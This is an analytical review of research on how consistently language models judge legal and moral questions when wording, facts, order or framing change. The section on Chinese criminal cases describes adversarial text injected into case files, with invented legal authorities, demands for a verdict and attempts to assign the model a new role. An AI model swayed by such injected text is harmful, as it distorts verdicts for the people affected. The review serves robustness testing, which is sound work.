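The best models now score close to 90% on a standard collection of legal tasks and earn top grades on some law school exams. Nearly all of these scores come from tests that use only one wording of each question. The few studies that vary the wording or the facts report much weaker results, although several used small or old models, few questions or doubtful scoring.

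### Legal tests and current scores

LegalBench is a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, such as spotting the legal issue in a set of facts or applying a rule to them. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Rewording the questions on general tests changes scores by far more than the 0.26 points between first and third place, so the ranking is almost no evidence of which model is better at legal work.

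Other tests use exams written for people. LEXam takes multiple-choice and essay questions from law school exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,218 multiple-choice questions from Indian law school entrance exams and exams for Delhi judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average was higher than that of the top human scorers on all four exams. On one of the judges' exams, it averaged 182.5 marks out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the top scorers.

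Gemini did worse on essays. Five advocates compared its answers with those of the top human scorer on the exam that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. They marked the answers without knowing which were Gemini's. The averages below are calculated from their individual marks.

| Paper | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Top human scorer | Lowest and highest mark for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
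| Practice and procedure | 68.4 | 81.6 | 69 and 98 |
| Advocacy and ethics | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69 and 78.5 |
| Leading cases | 62.4 | 74.4 | 73 and 76 |

Juvekar and colleagues call the result on leading cases a statistical tie, but four of the five markers put the human between 12 and 18 marks ahead. The markers complained of padding and missing precedents. They also noticed that some answers began with phrases like "As an aspiring Advocate on Record", from which they would have known that a model wrote them. Marks depended heavily on the marker. In procedure, one marker gave the human answers 69 and another gave the same answers 98.

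Newer tests give a model a whole piece of legal work to complete. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent receives an instruction and a client's documents, and must produce something a law firm could review. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains how Artificial Analysis runs 120 of these tasks from 24 areas of practice. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion in the rubric. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) marks legal research in the same way.

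All-or-nothing marking suits work in which one wrong clause can ruin a contract, but it magnifies small changes in performance. If every task has 30 criteria and a model has an independent 97% chance of meeting each one, it will pass about 40% of the tasks (0.97^30). If rewording the tasks lowers that chance to 95%, it will pass only about 21%. A robustness test on such tasks should therefore also report the share of criteria met, as Vals AI does for its own run of Harvey's benchmark.

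The choice of questions can affect a score as much as the marking does. *There is no free benchmark*, by Guha, Zhang and colleagues, describes a Thomson Reuters research tool that invented information in 33% of academics' queries but had an error rate of 10% in the company's own tests. Another company, Paxton AI, advertised a score above 94% on a dataset that asks only whether one case explicitly overruled another. Simple programs that count words get nearly all of those questions right.

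Professors at the University of Maryland had OpenAI's models take their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. In spring 2025, o3 got grades from A+ to B. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5, using a new "xhigh" reasoning effort setting, got two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists the five A-range grades as "three As, two As", probably because a minus sign was omitted from one group.

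The professors, led by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Donald Tobin, infer that progress on law exams may have stalled and that GPT-5.5 arguably did worse than o3. o3's lowest grade, in administrative law, came from applying the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to defer to government agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* after o3's training data ended. The professors attribute o3's second-lowest grade to human error.

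Eight grades are weak evidence for a plateau, and the professors accept that the result may be noise. Discounting o3's worst grades also biases the comparison unless GPT-5.5's worst grades get the same scrutiny. Because A+ is the highest grade, GPT-5.5 could not improve on o3 in a course where o3 already had one. The close scores at the top of LegalBench are also consistent with a plateau, but disputed answers to many of the remaining questions could produce the same pattern.

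### Questions from people without lawyers

A law exam gives the relevant facts in a sensible order, whereas people who represent themselves in court have to find those facts first. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that benchmarks therefore measure how well models do when a lawyer has already done much of the work. They call this an upper bound on the help a model can give. The lower bound is how well it does with a rambling account that leaves out an important date and misuses a legal term.

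About three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Federal judges and court clerks report that people without lawyers often omit material facts or bury them in a long story.

Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam. They made two kinds of change:

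- **Typos.** A program deleted a letter, swapped two letters or substituted a neighboring key in every second, third or fourth word.
- **Filler.** They put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on each side of the question. In another version, they inserted two such sentences after every sentence of the question and between the answer options.

Accuracy generally fell and the models changed rank, though more typos did not always mean a lower score.

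With so few questions, chance could account for much of this. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. At 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points. A 95% interval therefore extends about 9 or 10 points in each direction.

Using the same questions before and after the change makes the comparison more precise, because only answers that switch between right and wrong affect the difference. But if 25 of the 100 answers switch, the standard error of the difference is still about √25 / 100, or 5 percentage points. A drop of 8 points could easily be due to chance, and so could a change of rank between models with similar scores. Lou and Shin describe the experiment as far from definitive and call for larger samples and more runs.

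The changes also have problems. One typo in every four words is twice the density at which Hu and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall steeply. In the published example, Dr. Genius values a property "on demand" of a client, and a typo turns this into "no demand". The question is about contracts, so whether anyone asked for the valuation could matter. In the filler test, the researchers also removed all the line breaks, which makes the options harder to find even without the filler.

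Neither change tests the main argument, which is about missing and disordered facts. A better experiment would use the drafts from an earlier study that Lou and Shin cite, in which lawyers and members of the public wrote claims from the same facts for a mock online court. A researcher could give both sets of drafts to a model and compare its advice. If a lay draft omits an essential fact, the best reply is to ask for it, so the test would have to give credit for asking.

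People without lawyers may also need referrals to local services. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), 23 models met only 30–50% of the criteria for directing users to these services and did better at explaining the law. Exams would not reveal this weakness because they don't ask about local services.

### What "landscaping" means

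American judges often interpret a contract or statute as an ordinary speaker of English would. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether "landscaping" in a contractor's insurance policy included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom, who sat on the case, asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means and defended the practice in a separate opinion.

Newsom mainly argued that models should be able to predict how most people use a word because they learn from everything from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. A dictionary reflects the judgment of a few editors, and a judge's intuition reflects one person's. In a later case, Newsom more modestly described models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel add that a model can be imperfect as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

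*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims by putting 138 invented insurance disputes to 15 models, with the question about each dispute phrased in nine ways. In the landscaping example, John installs a trampoline for a family, their daughter is hurt on it, and he claims on his policy. The table shortens the nine questions. Its last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often a model's answer to each phrasing contradicted the answer it gave to most phrasings of the same dispute.

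| Question | Answer meaning "covered" | Against the model's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
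| A. Covered; B. Not covered | A | 39% |
| A. Not covered; B. Covered | B | 24% |

A model that consistently treats the policy as covering John must answer "no" to three of the yes-or-no questions and "yes" to the other four. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A would give answers that mean "covered" on five phrasings and "not covered" on four. The chatbot version of Llama 1B showed the five-to-four split that this habit would produce on 129 of the 138 disputes. If the researchers had used only the first two phrasings, the model might have looked perfectly robust.

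Models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. On average, 32% of a model's answers went against its own majority, compared with the 36% expected from tossing a coin for every answer. GPT-4 was much more consistent, at 18%, but it gave the same verdict under every phrasing for only five disputes. Random sampling of words can't explain these figures, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible first words instead of having the models write out replies.

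Some of the phrasings are unfair. In ordinary English, "no" in reply to "Is John not covered?" can mean that he isn't covered, which is the opposite of how the study counts it. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing with a negative statement confuses people too, and the human participants never saw the nine phrasings. But even without the four phrasings whose answers most often differed from the majority, the other five produced a unanimous verdict only 33% of the time.

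**Agreement with people.** In an earlier study, 1,338 American speakers of English had judged the same disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. Purushothama and colleagues subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered" and compared the result with the share of people who chose "covered". They measured agreement with R², the proportion of the variation in people's verdicts that a linear fit to the model's figures explains. GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. The chatbot version of Llama 70B reached 0.52 on that question, and no other model exceeded 0.27 on any phrasing.

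GPT-4's figures predicted the majority verdict in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". The 83% slightly overstates GPT-4's accuracy because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between the two verdicts.

In one dispute where GPT-4 was far from the human view, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The prompt may partly explain the gap, because it instructed GPT-4 to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bath is certainly an internal source. People may have rejected coverage because paint isn't water.

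Martínez reached a more favorable conclusion from real court cases. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, which Martínez argues is at least as good as the courts' record. This is the strongest support for Newsom's position, because a judge who misreads ordinary usage a quarter of the time would benefit from a tool that misreads it a fifth of the time. Purushothama and colleagues reply that this error rate is too high for a judge to accept the answers without further scrutiny. They also warn that parties could keep rewording a question until a model gave the answer they wanted.

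The obvious objection to their study is that it used old models. Apart from GPT-4, all were open models with at most 70 billion parameters and little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. They chose these models deliberately, because Newsom's argument relies on what a model learns from large amounts of text, but a judge today would use a reasoning model. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in phrasing when it reasoned first, although it still agreed only weakly with people.

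The warning about rewording therefore applies less to newer models, but it is still doubtful whether they reflect ordinary usage. Courts could also ask people directly. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that polling 100 ordinary speakers might be the best way to settle such questions.

### Irrelevant and material facts in criminal cases

Criminal cases allow a more precise test because the law specifies which facts matter. Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of Chinese cases. The facts differ within each pair, and the applicable articles of the criminal code may differ too. In one bribery case, they added an intermediary, a benefit in return for the bribe, and the suspect's surrender to the police. Because of the surrender, Article 67 applies and can reduce the sentence.

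They compared GPT-5.2 with their own system, LexGuard, which uses GPT-5.2 to read the case and a logic solver to check the law. LexGuard works in stages:

1. A language model turns each article into a list of conditions, such as the act, the intent, the amount and any exceptions. Automatic checks and known cases help to catch errors.
2. One agent reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defense lawyer. Each extracts facts and suggests articles.
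3. The solver, a program called Z3, tests whether the facts meet each article's conditions and rejects the articles that fail.
4. If the two agents' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the system goes back to the case.

In a drug case, for example, a man sold 2 grams of methamphetamine. The solver tried the penalty rules in order, starting with the most severe. The rules for large and medium quantities didn't apply, nor did the rule for small sales with serious circumstances. That left the rule for small sales without such circumstances, which sets a penalty of up to three years in prison.

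The table compares LexGuard with GPT-5.2 on its own and with GPT-5.2 given a few solved examples.

| Result | GPT-5.2 | With solved examples | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named exactly the right articles after a material change | 69.1% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| Picked exactly the right articles from a group of similar offenses | 58.6% | 62.5% | 88.7% |
| Gave the same articles after misleading text | 5.7% | 7.4% | 26.0% |
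| Right answers that became wrong after misleading text | 56.3% | 53.6% | 49.9% |

GPT-5.2 handled most material changes correctly. Solved examples alone produced more than half of LexGuard's improvement on these changes, with much less computation than the full system, which calls the model about ten times per case. The solver helps most clearly in distinguishing similar offenses, such as theft and fraud, where GPT-5.2 omitted an applicable article in 39% of cases, compared with 10% for LexGuard.

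In the last two rows, the added text attacked the model with invented legal authorities, demands for a particular verdict, attempts to give it a new role, and imitations of the required output. These results don't measure the effect of other changes, such as mentioning a defendant's wealth or paraphrasing clumsily, so they provide little evidence about irrelevant facts in general.

The models also started with very few correct answers. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 named exactly the right articles in only about 2% of these cases before the attack. Real cases in the datasets involve four or five articles on average, and omitting one makes the whole answer wrong. An answer also counts as changed if it includes just one extra article, which could happen when the same prompt is run twice.

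Chen and colleagues' figures for LexGuard conflict. They report that it was right both before and after the attack in 15.7% of cases, but their breakdown by type of attack shows it was right before the attack in at most 11.4% of cases. The two sets of figures therefore can't describe the same cases. In the breakdown, LexGuard gave only about two to four correct answers for each attack in each dataset, so a 50% success rate can mean that an attack changed just one or two answers.

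The drug case also shows that the solver can't check whether the facts it receives are true. According to the judgment, as printed in the paper, the police arrested the man, who had previously been in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. Both agents reported that he had turned himself in and had earlier convictions. The solver's logic was sound, but it accepted these false claims and so approved Article 65, on repeat offenders, which requires a previous criminal sentence. Chen and colleagues list such errors among the system's limitations, along with its inability to handle case law and deliberately vague rules.

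### Applying the wrong version of a law

A date that looks like background detail can determine which law governs a case. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021, but the older law generally still governs events before then. A court hearing a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may therefore have to apply a repealed statute.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022–2024, half under the old law and half under the new. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions the model named correctly, in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court named. If a court cites two articles and the model names both plus an irrelevant one, the model scores two-thirds.

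Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. With cases weighted equally, 69–94% of the errors came from citing the Civil Code where an older statute applied. o3 made the opposite mistake on the Maryland exam by using a doctrine that the Supreme Court had already abandoned.

The models mostly had the relevant legal knowledge. They correctly identified whether a given provision came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute 88–100% of the time, and scored above 80% on questions about when the new law applies to earlier events. More reasoning didn't reliably improve performance on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on them at every level of reasoning effort, while GPT-5.4 rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort.

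A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively helped more. It did not specify which version to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from about 0.14 to about 0.50, and GPT-5.4 at high effort from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to about 0.11.

These gains come from old-law cases alone. A reminder that made models favor older statutes would also raise scores on those cases, but lower them on new-law cases. To rule this out, a tester would need to give the same reminder with both kinds of case. Ideally, the test would include pairs of cases that differ only in the date of the decisive event and therefore in which law applies.

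### When both sides have a good case

The tests of Chinese law treat the court's decision as the correct answer. That is reasonable when a statute settles the matter, but less so for split appeals like those Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used.

Suttle and Lillis used 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, to study how arguments affect a model's verdict. Four models of varying skill acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. For each trial, the researchers picked a case at random and gave 20 model configurations the facts and one argument from each side, each written by a different advocate. Advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if arguments had no influence.

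They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as the difference between their numbers of wins, divided by twice the number of trials:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every trial. Averaged over all pairs, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58–70% of the time. For the pair with the biggest difference, the stronger advocate's share of wins ranged from 63% to over 90%, depending on the judge. It was about two-thirds when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro with a large reasoning budget, and about 90% when it was the chat version of DeepSeek 3.1.

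A low score isn't necessarily good, because a model that ignores both arguments, or picks whichever side comes first, would score near zero. A high score isn't necessarily bad either, because a new legal point is a legitimate reason for a court to change its verdict, though a more polished version of the same point is not.

To test whether weaker advocates lost because they missed important points, Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials after giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If so, the summary should have narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger advocates. For the leading closed models, average persuadability changed by at most 0.015, so missed points probably explain little of the stronger advocates' success. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside results for human judges, who may also favor the better advocate.

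Irrelevant facts can also influence human judges. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT a case that judges and law students had decided in earlier experiments. Sympathy seems to have influenced the human judges, but they avoided mentioning it in their reasons. GPT cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, and never mentioned policy. A formal explanation is weak evidence of what produced a verdict, so testers have to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes.

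Correct verdicts can also give a misleading picture of a model's legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that GPT-5.4 nearly always went through the steps of the court's legal test. But its accuracy came from favoring the more common outcome, not from applying the test well.

A single answer key is the wrong standard for a hard case, because two opposite verdicts may each be defensible. But it is still a clear failure if the verdict depends on a typo or on whose argument came first, and the losing party would have good reason to complain. Forcing the model to give the same verdict every time would not solve this, since a lawyer would then see a confident answer to a question that might easily have gone the other way. It is more informative to run the case several times, with the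 arguments in both orders, and report how the verdicts split.

Testers can identify hard cases by asking several lawyers to decide them independently. Where the lawyers agree, a model that reaches a different verdict is probably wrong. Where they disagree, testers can still check whether the model's verdict changes when a new fact clearly settles the dispute. For example, if John's policy expressly excluded trampolines, the exclusion would settle the case whatever "landscaping" means.

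## Moral verdicts and how they shift with presentation

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers mostly measure whether a model's verdict stays the same when they retell the story or ask about it differently. Small edits to the story rarely change the verdict, but changing how the question is asked often does. Recent models seem to favor one side consistently on most dilemmas, although requiring a "yes" or "no" answer can hide this.

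### Four ways to test moral judgment

The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire designed for people. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) adapted a scale that measures agreement with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Answers from 15 models matched neither the general public's nor established moral theories. Questionnaires are quick and come with human results for comparison, but they record only what a model writes about general principles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated values did not predict their later judgments.

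Forced choices test how a model weighs one value against another. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) described driverless cars with failed brakes and asked models which of two groups should die, "Case 1" or "Case 2". Like most people, the models generally spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 7B, a small early model. When the cases were relabeled "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed. The paper also found that some characteristics appeared more often under one label in Takemoto's scenarios, so a model that always picked Case 1 would have seemed to hold moral preferences.

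Everyday disputes are more realistic, and many studies take them from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and readers say who was in the wrong. A model that matches the readers' verdicts agrees with the users of one forum, who have heard only one side. The model may also have seen the post and its replies in training.

Researchers can also grade the reasons a model gives for its verdict. This can show that the model overlooked an argument, but even a good explanation may not have influenced the verdict. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) had models state a verdict first and then their reasons. Human readers checked 198 of the replies and found that the reasons contradicted the verdict in 26 (13%). Four small open models produced 21 of those 26.

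### Retelling the same dispute

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, by Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva, is the largest test of how well verdicts on everyday disputes hold when the disputes are retold. The researchers took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and used a language model to write 11 altered versions of each. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault, or that more information was needed.

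Three versions had surface edits, such as a missing sentence or an added remark about the weather. Two were meant to change the point of view, and six added persuasive remarks. The table shows how often each kind of change altered a model's usual verdict, meaning its most common verdict in three runs of the original post. The second column shows how often those three runs did not all give the same verdict.

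| Model | Original runs not unanimous | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

**Surface edits.** Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% of verdicts that changed as noise because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of disputes across three identical runs. That comparison is too lenient, because three runs have more chances to differ than the single run on each edited version. If three runs disagree on 8.3% of disputes, one further run should differ from the usual verdict on only about 3–6%. Surface edits therefore probably changed a few verdicts. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which was the most consistent model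 on the original posts but changed its verdict about as often as the others after surface edits.

**Point of view.** The 24.3% is harder to interpret because these versions also changed the question. The original prompt named the Reddit forum and asked whether the narrator was "the asshole". The new versions did not mention Reddit and used different verdict labels, such as "at fault". Someone can be at fault in a quarrel without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct.

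The first-person version, which kept the viewpoint of the original post, changed 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person version changed 27.3%. Most of the effect therefore probably came from the new question and labels, and the change of viewpoint added perhaps six percentage points.

**Persuasive remarks.** A line saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. That share also rose, by 1.9 points, when narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong.

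In one post, a man asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted Earl Grey, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody for the original post. The altered post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, and three models then blamed him. The edit also removed his self-doubt, so the harsher verdicts may not be errors.

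Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed most often, and verdicts against the other party changed least. The reported rates were 54% for "no one at fault" and 9% for "other at fault". The order is more reliable than the figures, because the rates for the four verdicts would imply an overall rate of at least 18%, well above the reported 12.4%. Of the changes, 58% reversed whether the narrator was blamed at all.

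### Asking for the verdict differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story fixed and changed how they asked for a verdict. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unaltered posts, reversing that order changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate text that developers use to set a model's behavior, changed 22.5%. They also gave the model the post with no instructions.

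On a larger sample of 1,200 texts, these three ways of asking all produced the same verdict in only 35.7% of model-dispute pairs. This figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because another model had to sort the free-text replies to the prompt without instructions into verdicts. In a check of 59 replies, that model agreed with one human rater on 48% and the other on 56%, while the raters agreed with each other on 68%.

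The three prompts with instructions avoid this problem. Verdicts matched across all three in 59–68% of cases, depending on the model, whereas verdicts from three runs of one prompt matched in 87–96%. Even this gap is somewhat inflated, because the 1,200 texts contained equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts went against the other party, and those verdicts change least.

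The prompt without instructions is closest to ordinary use, since few people give a chatbot a list of possible verdicts. The share of replies blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% under this prompt. About a fifth of replies to the unaltered posts contained no verdict, and many offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

Reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three prompts with instructions in 69.2% of cases when it reasoned at length and 67.8% when it didn't. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary version.

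The models' written reasoning suggests that one cause is taking sides too early. In 58% of 9,819 traces, the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both parties. In many traces the model later reconsidered its verdict, but often superficially. Another model rated this rechecking as serious in 50% of Claude's traces and in only 14% of those from QwQ-32B, which often interrupted itself with "but wait".

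Disputes that were rechecked under all three prompts got the same verdict only 38% of the time, compared with 76% for disputes that were never rechecked. The models tended to recheck the same disputes, so these were probably the hard ones, and the gap doesn't show that rechecking makes verdicts less stable.

### Comparing models with people

People's moral judgments also shift with wording and order, so a model's inconsistency is hard to interpret without human results. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave chatbots the same wording, options and rating scales that people had received. This allows a direct comparison, but a model's tendency to choose the first option could still look like a moral difference from people.

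Some well-known framing effects also involve more than wording. *A moral Turing test* (2026) describes how people are less willing to save others by pushing someone off a footbridge than by diverting a trolley toward one person. Two older GPT-3.5 models showed the same pattern. The number of deaths is the same, but using someone's body to stop a trolley may be morally different from diverting it.

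A cleaner test changes only the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, a peer-reviewed paper, compared four models with three groups of between 285 and 491 people. They looked for two biases:

- **Omission bias** is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would do more good.
- **Yes-no bias** is a preference for one of the two words. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call. Answering "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call?" is contradictory.

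The models had a stronger omission bias than people, and most, unlike people, also favored answering "no". According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers to dilemmas based on Reddit posts differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two forms of the question, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99% of the time when it meant changing nothing.

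Both biases seem to come from training a model to be a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases but the version without that training had neither. The models in this comparison date from 2024, so the gap between people and current models may differ.

### Separating "no" from doing nothing

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the model must decide whether to tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model must decide whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it has chosen inaction over a consistent outcome for the deer.

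The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini also answered "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, so it was less consistent overall than Llama 3.1 70B, which gave two "no" answers in 11% of pairs and two "yes" answers in 5%. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model had given conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate of two "no" answers was about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the usable ones.

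The test gives the same score to a model that favors the word "no" and one that dislikes intervening, because "no" always means doing nothing. Answering "no" both times can also be a coherent position if you think the decision belongs to your friend.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates several of these influences in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The models answered both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", with "yes" printed first in some prompts and "no" in others. Another set of questions used neutral labels such as A and B. The bias score is a difference between two probabilities:

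bias = (chance of choosing a course when "yes" means choosing it) − (chance when "no" means choosing it)

A score of 0 means the form of the question makes no difference, and −1 means the model always says "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without reasoning. Of this, the word "no" itself accounted for −0.70 and its position on the page for the remaining −0.21. With reasoning, the model's score was 0.70 closer to zero.

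GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 without reasoning, which looks almost unbiased. But with neutral labels, it had a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. Reversing a yes-or-no question would not have revealed this bias.

Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, using 24 different forms of the question. Each model ranked the dilemmas in much the same order under all 24. When the models instead stated a decision in their own words, two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions, and the decisions closely matched the ratings (median correlation 0.87). The judges' task was much easier than in the Reddit study, because they only had to identify which of two courses the model had chosen.

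### Adding "not" to the question

Elkins and Chun asked 16 models to agree or disagree with statements about 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. Some prompts included the statement that he should rob it, and others included the statement that he should not. Disagreeing with the second statement counted as endorsing the robbery.

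If disagreeing with a "should not" statement counts as endorsing the action, the four small open models endorsed the proposed actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". They disagreed with 76% of the "should" statements and 77% of the "should not" statements, so they may have had little opinion about robbery and simply tended to answer "disagree". Endorsement changed less among commercial models, rising from 25% to 34% for American ones and falling from 37% to 21% for Chinese ones.

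The prompt didn't explain what the models were agreeing or disagreeing with. A model that answered "disagree" to "He should not rob the store" may have meant that it disagreed with robbery. The human coding supports this explanation. Of 102 replies counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) did not endorse the action, and 25 of those argued against it. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that models supported the action 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not". That gap is far smaller than the original gap for small models, and a sample of 198 replies is too small to measure it precisely.

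The paper's most dramatic result, 100% endorsement by the small models, comes from a different kind of sentence, for example that the repairman should not save his daughter if that meant robbing the store. Many people who oppose robbery would hesitate to agree.

### Do models rank moral values?

If someone thinks that lying is worse than stealing and stealing is worse than cheating, they should also think that lying is worse than cheating. This property is called transitivity. If they instead say that cheating is worse than lying, their judgments form a cycle that no ranking can describe.

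Wasson and colleagues tested five models for transitivity by asking them which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong was described briefly and violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, which made 21 pairs. Each model judged six sets of wrongs in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly, so random sampling of words did not affect the results.

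In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fit a single ranking. Seven principles can be ranked in 7! = 5,040 ways, but 21 two-way choices can form 2^21 = 2,097,152 patterns, so choosing at random would produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time. The preferences were often weak, however. The model gave at least a 90% probability to the higher-ranked wrong in every pair in only eight sets.

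Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been swaps between two nearly tied principles, but others were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong in the original order and second from last in the reverse order.

A model that always picks the first option can produce a ranking of principles. If the order within each pair follows a fixed list, the model's choices will reproduce that list, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Choices that fit a ranking are therefore weak evidence of moral judgment unless the ranking stays the same when the order is reversed. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of 12 sets and giving the same result in both orders for three of its six sets of wrongs.

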